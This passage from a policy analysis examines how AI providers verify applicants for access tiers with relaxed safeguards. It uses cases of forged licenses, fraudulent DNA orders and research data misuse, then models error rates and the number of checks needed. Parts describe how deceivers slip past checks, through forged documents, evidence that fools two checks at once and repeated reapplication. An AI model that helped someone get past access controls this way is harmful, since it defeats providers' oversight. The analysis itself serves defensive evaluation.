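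Three cases are too few to establish a failure rate. If the applications were a random sample, one approval out of three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The test was also easy, because the rooms were empty. The two refusals are good evidence that a visit can catch a careless fraud, but GAO didn't try a furnished office with a well-prepared manager.

For a firm like Calder Testing, an AI provider's nearest equivalent to inspecting a storage container would be an unscripted conversation with the testers about their recent work, followed by a call to one of the clients. The fictitious companies in 2015 were stopped mostly by a request for something that a real company would already have. A provider can make the same kind of request by video, though it would learn less about a firm whose staff all work on laptops at home.

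### Forged licenses

In GAO's 2007 and 2015 tests, investigators also altered the genuine license and got sellers to agree to supply more radioactive material than the NRC or the state had approved. The sellers relied on a copy of the license without checking with the agency that issued it. The licensing official had no part in this failure.

In a newer test of this weakness, described in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators forged licenses instead of applying for them. Two US sellers shipped radioactive material, which the investigators refused on delivery so that it was returned. According to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, GAO had set up five shell companies, and a third order failed because someone identified the license as fraudulent. This appears to be an attempted purchase from a foreign seller that GAO describes. The seller contacted the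 state agency named on the license, the agency recognized the forgery, and the FBI contacted the investigators. The seller lost a sale by checking the license, which US rules didn't require it to do.

The sellers were checking a document, not judging an application, so the result is little evidence of how well a reviewer would assess Calder. It is directly relevant to the accreditations, grant awards and committee approvals that applicants send to AI providers. A reviewer who only looks at a copy of one of these is making roughly the same check as the two US sellers. The foreign seller contacted the issuer, which a reviewer could also do.

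The weakness remained after the tests. NRC officials told GAO in 2022 that the likely consequences of a dirty bomb made with this quantity of material didn't justify an immediate order to sellers. They planned a new rule instead. According to GAO, the commissioners announced in March 2024 that they couldn't reach a decision, and NRC confirms that they didn't approve the proposed rule. In 2026 GAO was still asking for security features to ensure that buyers use only valid licenses.

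### DNA orders for the 1918 influenza virus

Esvelt (2024) described a larger test to a Senate committee in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*. With the FBI's approval, his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered DNA fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The customer had no connection to influenza research, gave a false name and falsely claimed to work for an organization that does no laboratory work.

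The published paper, *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 2026), confirms both figures. Only one of the 36 companies asked for evidence that a third party had authorized the work. The orders were legal because US rules on dangerous pathogens didn't cover the fragments, but government guidance advised companies that found a worrying sequence to contact the biosafety officer at the customer's institution.

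Some of the 36 companies may have accepted the false customer's order without checking the story, while others may have checked it and believed it. Gene synthesis companies usually question only flagged orders, so a company whose software missed the influenza fragments had little reason to investigate. A company whose software found them may have decided not to ask. Edison and colleagues say they couldn't determine from their test which explanation applied to most of the companies.

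| What happened inside the company | What failed | What an AI provider could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The software missed the sequence, and nobody questioned the customer | Product screening | A check that starts only after an alarm is no better than the alarm |
| The software found the sequence, and the company shipped without asking | The decision to follow up | Staff need a rule and a reason to ask |
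| The company asked, and accepted a false answer | The customer check itself | Reviewers need evidence that the applicant doesn't control |

Some evidence suggests that part of the problem was companies' failure to follow up on what they detected. Several members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry group, told the team afterward that they had detected controlled sequences but shipped the fragments because each was legal and harmless on its own. Some said they would lose customers to less cautious companies if they asked for authorization.

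The company that asked for authorization had recognized part of the gene for ricin, a toxin, and asked to verify the work with a biosafety officer. It shipped influenza fragments to the same customer without comment, so whether it asked questions depended on what its software detected. This single request doesn't show how many of the other companies would have accepted a false explanation if they had asked for one.

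For a second test, the team waited until several weeks after the date by which law enforcement had expected to speak to the companies, then ordered influenza fragments from eight US firms outside the consortium. This time it didn't disguise the fragments. All eight firms shipped them, and none asked for authorization, verified the customer's identity or reported the order to the authorities. Either the firms weren't screening for the virus or they didn't act on what they found. A subtle flaw in the software can't easily explain this result.

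*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the industry consortium called the original test misleading, saying the companies knew of an affiliation with MIT. This conflicts with Esvelt's testimony that the customer claimed to work elsewhere. If a company believed it was dealing with MIT, its decision to ship was more reasonable, though an MIT affiliation wouldn't show that anyone had approved work on the 1918 virus. Each company's order records and correspondence could settle the matter. Until someone publishes them, the figure of 36 out of 38 is firm evidence of what the companies shipped but weaker evidence of what they believed about the customer.

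In response to the test, operators of several commercial screening systems said they would update their software. Edison and colleagues also report that more companies serving French researchers adopted screening tools after 2024, when France's rules on DNA fragments became widely known. They give no numbers, and Esvelt helped develop one of the free tools they recommend. The US government had made screening a condition of federal research funding, but Epstein and colleagues explain that an executive order reversed this in mid-2025 and left future policy uncertain.

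An earlier test by a journalist also had a limited effect. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA. That summer, seven gene synthesis companies formed a consortium to agree on common security practices and worked with the FBI on a way to report suspicious orders. The group depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

The 95% shipping rate doesn't apply to AI access programs. OpenAI and Anthropic check every applicant before they relax the safeguards, so their checks don't depend on software noticing a suspicious request. But AI companies face the same commercial pressure, because they can also lose customers by asking more questions than their competitors. They also have the same difficulty seeing the whole project. An AI provider can't see what an approved user asks a competitor's model, just as no gene synthesis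 company could tell what the customer had ordered from the other 37.

### Genuine researchers with a different project

The license and DNA tests used invented people or organizations. In two well-known cases involving research data, the applicant was a real academic with a university post.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds genetic data from volunteers who agreed to let scientists study it. A researcher who wants the restricted data has to describe the planned research, and an official at their institution has to vouch for the request by signing it. An NIH committee then decides whether the project fits the volunteers' consent. Approval covers only the research described.

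In 2019 a tenured professor at Cleveland State University and several co-authors published a paper on genetic ancestry and intelligence that used data he had obtained from NIH. Other academics complained, and NIH concluded that he had broken the terms of his access. The university dismissed him in 2022. He sued, arguing that it had punished him for his conclusions about race and intelligence.

The NIH findings concern how he used the data, not whether his conclusions were right or offensive. An access committee that withdrew data because it disliked a result would not be enforcing an agreement. The case shows that a project can be improper even when the applicant's identity and the institution's signature are valid. It doesn't establish what he intended when he applied, because a false plan and a plan that changed later can lead to the same unauthorized analysis.

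The Facebook case involved many more people. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz as a Facebook app. Facebook has said he presented it as a research app for psychologists. In 2014 he used the app to collect data for a commercial project with the parent company of Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. A few hundred thousand people took the quiz, but Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect information about their friends. Facebook later estimated that the project could have affected up to 87 million people.

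Kogan has said that he changed the app's terms to allow commercial use and that Facebook did nothing about it. Facebook required developers to provide their terms, but in 2018 its chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, told a committee of the British Parliament that the company hadn't read all of the app's terms. An AI provider that collects long project descriptions could make the same mistake if nobody compares a new version with the old one.

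Facebook's one useful check was a review, introduced in May 2014, for apps that wanted more than basic data. It rejected Kogan's request because the data wouldn't improve the app for its users. But existing apps could keep their old access for another year, and his did. A provider that raises its standards should therefore review the people it has already approved, or at least those with the most dangerous access.

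Journalists exposed the project in December 2015. Facebook removed the app and asked those involved to certify that they had deleted the data. In March 2018, journalists reported that copies still existed. Facebook had no direct way to check the certifications because the files were on other people's computers.

### Which checks fit which lies

| Case | What was false or undisclosed | What exposed it | What might have exposed it sooner |
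|---|---|---|---|
| License from the NRC, 2007 | The people and the business | GAO told the NRC | A site visit |
| License from a state, 2007 | The people and the business | GAO withdrew when the examiner announced a visit | Nothing further needed |
| Three license applications, 2015 | The businesses and their plans | Site visits and follow-up questions in two cases; GAO in the other | The same scrutiny in all three |
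| Forged licenses, 2022 | The approval itself | A seller's inquiry to the state in one case; GAO in the others | Confirmation from the issuer for every sale |
| 1918 influenza orders | The customer's name and employer, on the testers' account | The testers told the companies | Better sequence screening, then a call to the institution |
| NIH genetic data | Use outside the approved terms | Complaints from other academics | A comparison of the analysis with the approved plan |
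| Facebook data | The commercial purpose | Journalists | Someone reading the revised terms, and a new review of the app |

A site visit would have helped little in the last two cases, because visitors to either university would have found a professor who did work there. A second contact would have helped only if that person knew about the undisclosed work. A co-author or business partner might have known, but a head of department might not. The same is true of Dorothy Kemp's private agreement to pass on her influenza results.

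Monitoring could have caught more, but only with a precise project description to compare the activity against. Once an approved researcher downloads NIH data, NIH can't see each calculation run on it. An AI provider can see each request, so it is better placed to notice an unauthorized analysis. Facebook could see how much data Kogan's app collected but not whom he was collecting it for, and an AI provider would be no better placed to notice an undisclosed client.

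The pattern in the table partly reflects how people find these cases. Investigators can set up a company fairly easily, but persuading a real professor to deceive a regulator for a test is much harder. Deliberate tests therefore mostly measure checks on people and organizations, and the evidence about false projects comes from two scandals. These came to light because one researcher published a paper and the other's project attracted journalists. A researcher who did unauthorized work and told nobody would be missing from the record, so nobody can tell from these two cases how common such work is.

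### Measuring false acceptance in an AI access program

Most published figures on AI access programs don't measure how well the programs catch false applications. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests of their tiers show how much help a model gives, but not how often the wrong person gets access. Anthropic's count of fraudulent distillation accounts covers only the accounts the company found, and most of that evidence concerns ordinary access to its models.

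The missing figure is the false acceptance rate, the number of false applications a program approves divided by the number it decides. An outside team could measure it with the provider's permission. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US research group, planned a comparable test of gene synthesis companies for 2024 and 2025. Its *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a design in which testers vary the customers and the risk of the sequences, send orders through the companies' normal channels, and report the results anonymously. EBRC (2025) later urged the US government to support such tests by trusted third parties.

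A test of an AI program could work as follows:

1. A few senior people at the provider authorize the test and inform law enforcement. The reviewers know that tests happen but not which applications belong to them.
2. The outside team submits applications that each contain one false claim, about the person, affiliation, authority, organization, project or users. Any real institution whose name appears has agreed to take part.
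3. The team mixes in truthful applications of similar quality, because a program that refused everyone would have a false acceptance rate of zero.
4. If reviewers approve a false application, the provider blocks the account before anyone can use it. The testers never receive restricted help.
5. The team records the decision, how long it took and which check, if any, raised a doubt.
6. The provider gets the details privately and has time to fix the problems. The team then tests again and publishes the rates without a guide to what worked.

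Changing one claim at a time matters because an entirely invented applicant can fail for several reasons. If reviewers reject a fake firm because its registration number doesn't exist, the team doesn't learn whether they would have questioned its fake client. The team would also have to decide how to count applications it withdraws, such as the one GAO withdrew when the state examiner announced her visit. Counting them as caught seems fair if a real deceiver would also have given up, but the team should list them separately.

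The test needs more applications than GAO used. Even if reviewers catch all *n* false applications in the test, the true false acceptance rate could still be above zero. The upper limit on that rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* for large samples.

| False applications, all caught | The true rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
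| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A team that wanted 30 applications for each of the six claims would need 180. That is feasible for a tier that receives thousands of applications, but not for Anthropic's Specialized Access, where a sudden influx of new power-grid testers would reveal the test. For such a small tier, a provider would learn more by having outsiders reexamine the files of everyone it has approved and contact issuers and clients again.

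False projects are the hardest part to test. A believable version of Kemp's case would need a real virologist, a university that had agreed to the deception, and an undisclosed partner whom the reviewer could in principle discover. A team could arrange perhaps ten of these, which would give only a very rough estimate of how often reviewers catch them, but would show whether reviewers ever ask who else will receive the results.

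The same volunteers could test monitoring after approval by using a specially restricted account to make harmless requests outside their declared scope. The team would record whether anybody noticed and how long it took. In Kemp's case, this would test whether the provider detects a change of subject, but not whether it learns of her undisclosed partner.

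## How many honest applicants are delayed to stop a dishonest one

A provider that had measured its false acceptance rate would still have to decide how strict its checks should be. Stricter checks stop more dishonest applicants but also delay more honest ones. Most applicants are probably honest, so even a small error rate among them can delay hundreds of people.

### What a flag says about an applicant

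The false rejection rate is the share of honest applicants whom a provider refuses or delays. This rate and the false acceptance rate are not enough to calculate the chance that a flagged applicant is dishonest, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all applicants who are dishonest.

Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of dishonest applicants that a check flags and *f* the share of honest applicants that it flags. Out of *N* applications, *bN* are dishonest, and the check flags *sbN* of them. It also flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of the honest ones. Dividing the dishonest flags by all the flags gives Bayes' rule:

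P(dishonest, given a flag) = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a provider receives 10,000 applications, 20 of them dishonest, and its check flags 80% of the dishonest applicants and 5% of the honest ones. These figures are invented.

| | Dishonest | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 499 | 515 |
| Passed | 4 | 9,481 | 9,485 |

Only 16 of the 515 flagged applicants, or about 3%, are dishonest. The check correctly clears 95% of honest applicants, but it still flags about 31 honest people for every dishonest one.

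The flag is still useful, because a flagged applicant has a 3.1% chance of being dishonest, up from 0.2% before the flag. That is enough to justify asking the applicant a question, but not accusing them of lying. OpenAI can ask such questions of enterprise applicants to Daybreak, who must be willing to clarify their answers both before and after they get access. Feldman and colleagues think automated filters with high false-positive rates are poorly suited to biological design, and want a flag to start a human review.

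Human review is slow, though. If each flagged application took two hours, one person would need 1,030 hours, or about six months, to review all 515, and 998 of those hours would go to honest applicants. A reviewer who sees 31 honest files for every dishonest one may also start to expect innocent explanations and check less carefully.

### When approval does more good than harm

How strict the provider should be depends on what each mistake costs. Let *B* be the benefit of giving access to an honest applicant, *H* the harm of giving it to a dishonest one, and *p* the probability that a particular applicant is dishonest. Approval brings an expected benefit of (1 − *p*)*B* and an expected harm of *pH*. The provider should approve when the benefit is larger, which means when

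*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If one dishonest approval does 10,000 times as much harm as one honest approval does good, the threshold is 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. In the example, 4 of the 9,485 applicants who passed are dishonest, or about 0.04%. Approving all 9,485 would do 9,481*B* of good and 40,000*B* of harm. The provider therefore shouldn't approve anyone based on this check alone, although all but four of the people it would turn away are honest.

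If everyone who passed takes a second check with the same error rates, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, an average of 0.8 dishonest applicants get through. The dishonest share of the approved group falls to about 0.009%, just under the threshold. But the second check flags another 474 honest people, so the two checks together delay 973, almost a tenth of all honest applicants.

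| Independent checks | Dishonest applicants approved, on average | Dishonest share of approved group | Honest applicants held up in total | Honest applicants the latest check holds up for each dishonest one it stops | Approval does more good than harm if *H* is below about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.2% | 0 | – | 500*B* |
| 1 | 4 | 0.04% | 499 | 31 | 2,400*B* |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.009% | 973 | 148 | 11,000*B* |
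| 3 | 0.16 | 0.002% | 1,423 | 704 | 53,000*B* |

Each extra check delays more honest applicants for each dishonest one it stops, because fewer dishonest applicants are left to find. The first check delays 31 honest applicants for each dishonest one it stops, and the third delays about 700. If a provider refuses everyone a check flags, the third check is worth adding only when approving a dishonest applicant does more than about 700 times as much harm as approving an honest one does good.

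### Why higher tiers ask for more

The last column of the table supports tiered checks. Applying three checks to every applicant would delay 1,423 honest people, including many who only wanted help with malware analysis. A single check for everyone would be too lenient with people who wanted to attack power grids, even in a simulation.

The number of checks should depend on the ratio of harm to benefit, not on harm alone. In Anthropic's test of simulated cyber operations, the model completed four of 50 attempts under Defense Access and 34 under Red Team Access. If harm rises in proportion, from 1,200*B* to 10,200*B*, one check is enough for Defense Access, but Red Team Access needs two. But honest penetration testers also get more from the higher tier. If their benefit rose in the same proportion, the ratio would stay at 1,200 and one check would be enough for both.

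Stricter checks for a higher tier therefore make sense only if the stronger access increases the possible harm more than the benefit. This is plausible for power grids, where a successful attack could cut power to a city, while another authorized test may add little to those the operator already runs.

The same test gives less support for a large step between Anthropic's two upper tiers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports that the Red Team result was effectively the same as the 67.6% success rate of the model with no safeguards, the condition that represents Specialized Access. An attacker would gain about as much from either tier for operations like these. But the Red Team safeguards didn't block any of the test's tasks, so the result can't measure the value of the techniques that only Specialized Access allows.

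Benefits also differ between applicants in the same tier. When OpenAI decides what access to approve in Daybreak, it considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, along with identity, risk and intended use. In the formula, *B* is larger for a water utility than for a hobbyist, so the utility can get access on weaker evidence. This also gives impostors more reason to pose as the utility.

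### When both checks rely on the same evidence

The second check helped so much only because its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Suppose instead that the four dishonest applicants who passed had each sent a forged statement of work. One reviewer would find the document convincing, and a second would find that it matched the application, because the forger wrote both.

All four dishonest applicants pass again. If the second reviewer still wrongly flags 5% of the honest applicants, another 474 of them are delayed for no benefit. The dishonest share of the approved group rises slightly, from 0.042% to 0.044%, because the second check removed only honest people.

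A check's average detection rate can hide whether repeating the check would catch more dishonest applicants. An 80% rate could mean that every dishonest applicant has an 80% chance of failing. It could also mean that, out of 20 dishonest applicants, the 16 careless ones always fail and the four careful ones always pass. A provider would see the same result after one check in either case, but in the second it could repeat the check a hundred times without catching anyone else.

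Even a little overlap matters in the example, because the approved group is just below the 0.01% threshold. If one in thirty of the dishonest applicants who passed the first check had evidence certain to pass the second, the group would be back above it.

The second check should therefore use evidence that the applicant would have to forge separately. For Calder Testing, calling the water company is a better second check than reading the statement of work again. Anthropic's requirements for smaller testing firms partly meet this standard, since a company register, a certification body and a client are separate sources. However, a firm can send a redacted document instead of a client reference.

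Feldman and colleagues expect each of their three layers (an institution's endorsement, screening of outputs and monitoring of behavior) to add security independently of the others. The layers check different things, so someone with a stolen password might get past the endorsement but be caught by the monitoring. A false project is more likely to get past all three. In Dorothy Kemp's case, all three layers rely on what she declared, so their errors are closely correlated.

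### What waiting costs

Many held-up applicants lose only some time, but the example assumes they lose the whole benefit of access. Suppose access is worth *B* over a year, spread evenly. If the 499 flagged honest applicants were refused for that year, they would lose 499*B* in total. If all 9,980 honest applicants had to wait two weeks, they would lose about 383*B*, while a two-day wait would lose them about 55*B*. A slow review of everyone can therefore do nearly as much damage as wrongly refusing one honest applicant in twenty.

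Anthropic's targets for reviewing applications have changed several times. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gave a target of two business days in July 2026, when the Cyber Verification Program had a single level of access. In October, Anthropic aimed to decide or ask for more information within seven business days. By early December, its targets were two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access. Anthropic warned that Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand, but did not say how long they took.

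Approval for client work takes about another week, so Calder could wait three weeks even if Anthropic met both targets. The assumption that the benefit is spread evenly over a year is wrong for a firm like Calder, which might lose the whole job in the first week if its contract starts on Monday.

Interim access to a lower tier makes waiting less disruptive for a team that also does defensive work, but it helps a pure penetration tester much less. A dishonest applicant gets only the same limited access in the meantime, so the arrangement adds little security risk.

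Project Glasswing provides some evidence about the benefit. Its partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems between April and July 2026, according to Help Net Security. ETV Bharat adds that Anthropic's figures came from 33 reports covering only some of the partners. That averages roughly 3,900 vulnerabilities per report in four months, so a two-week delay could have postponed the discovery of several hundred at a typical large partner. The count is Anthropic's own, and nobody has published how many of the flaws the partners would have found without Mythos. A six-person testing firm would also find far fewer than a company the size of Amazon.

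### Reapplying after a refusal

In July, Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and offered a form for reports and appeals. In its December guidance, it instead tells refused applicants that they can reapply after seven days.

If all the flagged applicants in the example reapply, and each attempt is independent, 474 of the 499 honest ones are approved. On average, 3.2 of the 16 dishonest ones are too, which raises the number of dishonest approvals from 4 to 7.2. If each dishonest approval does 10,000*B* of harm, allowing second attempts does far more harm than good. If the harm were only 100*B*, it would be worthwhile, so a provider has a better case for easy reapplication in its lowest tier than in its highest.

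Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a check misses 20% of dishonest applicants, the chance that one of them gets through at least once in *n* independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^*n*. That is 49% after three attempts and 67% after five. With a two-day review and a seven-day wait, an applicant could have five decisions in 38 days. The waiting period slows the applicant but doesn't reduce the chance of success on each attempt.

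Attempts are rarely independent. A consistent reviewer should give the same file the same answer, but an applicant who changes the file may do better, whether by adding a missing certificate or a better forgery. The provider can tell some of these cases apart by keeping the refused application and comparing it with the new one. A new certificate is easy to explain, but if Calder's client was a water company last week and is a bank this week, the reviewer should call both.

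In July, OpenAI's cyber program did not let applicants retry verification. By November, OpenAI let people try again if the verification page offered another attempt, but its support staff couldn't override a decision.

A repeated check can also reverse a correct decision. In the OpenAI forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user describes having access for more than a month, losing it in August and then failing the new verification that support had recommended. Another user also reports being approved and later refused. These accounts are unverified, and OpenAI reviews such applicants under its current requirements, which may have changed since they were first approved. If neither the requirements nor the applicant's circumstances changed, one of the two decisions was wrong.

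Applicants can also try again with a different provider. A poster in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* says that Anthropic's program approved them instantly, while OpenAI's verification kept failing. A second provider helps an honest researcher whom the first wrongly rejected, but a dishonest applicant who tries three providers, each with an independent 20% false acceptance rate, has a 49% chance of getting into at least one.

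### The missing inputs

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the number of applications it receives, the share that are dishonest or its two error rates. Nobody has published an agreed value for *B* or *H* either. The conclusions depend heavily on some of these inputs and very little on others. In each row of the next table, *H* is still 10,000*B* and the checks are independent.

| Change to the example | Dishonest share of flagged applicants | Dishonest share of those who pass one check | Checks needed to get below the threshold |
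|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0.04% | 2 |
| 1 dishonest applicant in 10,000, not 20 | 0.2% | 0.002% | 1 |
| 200 dishonest applicants in 10,000 | 25% | 0.4% | 4 |
| The check flags 95% of the dishonest | 4% | 0.011% | 2 |
| The check flags 1% of the honest | 14% | 0.04% | 2 |

Reducing false flags from 5% to 1% spares about 400 honest applicants a delay but hardly changes the risk in the approved group. That risk depends mainly on the base rate and on how many dishonest applicants the check misses.

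The base rate will probably also change when a provider changes its checks. Stricter checks may lower it by discouraging dishonest applicants, but they may also raise it by discouraging honest people who can't easily produce the documents. If half of the honest applicants in the example gave up and all 20 dishonest ones stayed, the base rate would double to 0.4%, and the share of dishonest applicants among those who passed one check would also roughly double.

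A provider that defines "dishonest" to include every firm that conceals a harmless client will find a higher base rate than one that counts only people with harmful plans. It should then use a much lower average *H*, because most of the lies it counts would do little damage.

To estimate the base rate of dishonest applicants, a provider would have to investigate a random sample of real applicants. Tests with deliberately false applications can't measure it, because the testers decide how many to send.

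To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.01% of approved applicants are dishonest, a provider would need to investigate about 30,000 of them and find that none were dishonest. That is three times the number of applications in the example, and each investigation would have to be thorough enough to expose a careful lie. If the provider reduced the possible harm to 1,000*B*, for example by approving access to fewer techniques, the threshold would rise to about 0.1% and 3,000 such investigations would be enough.
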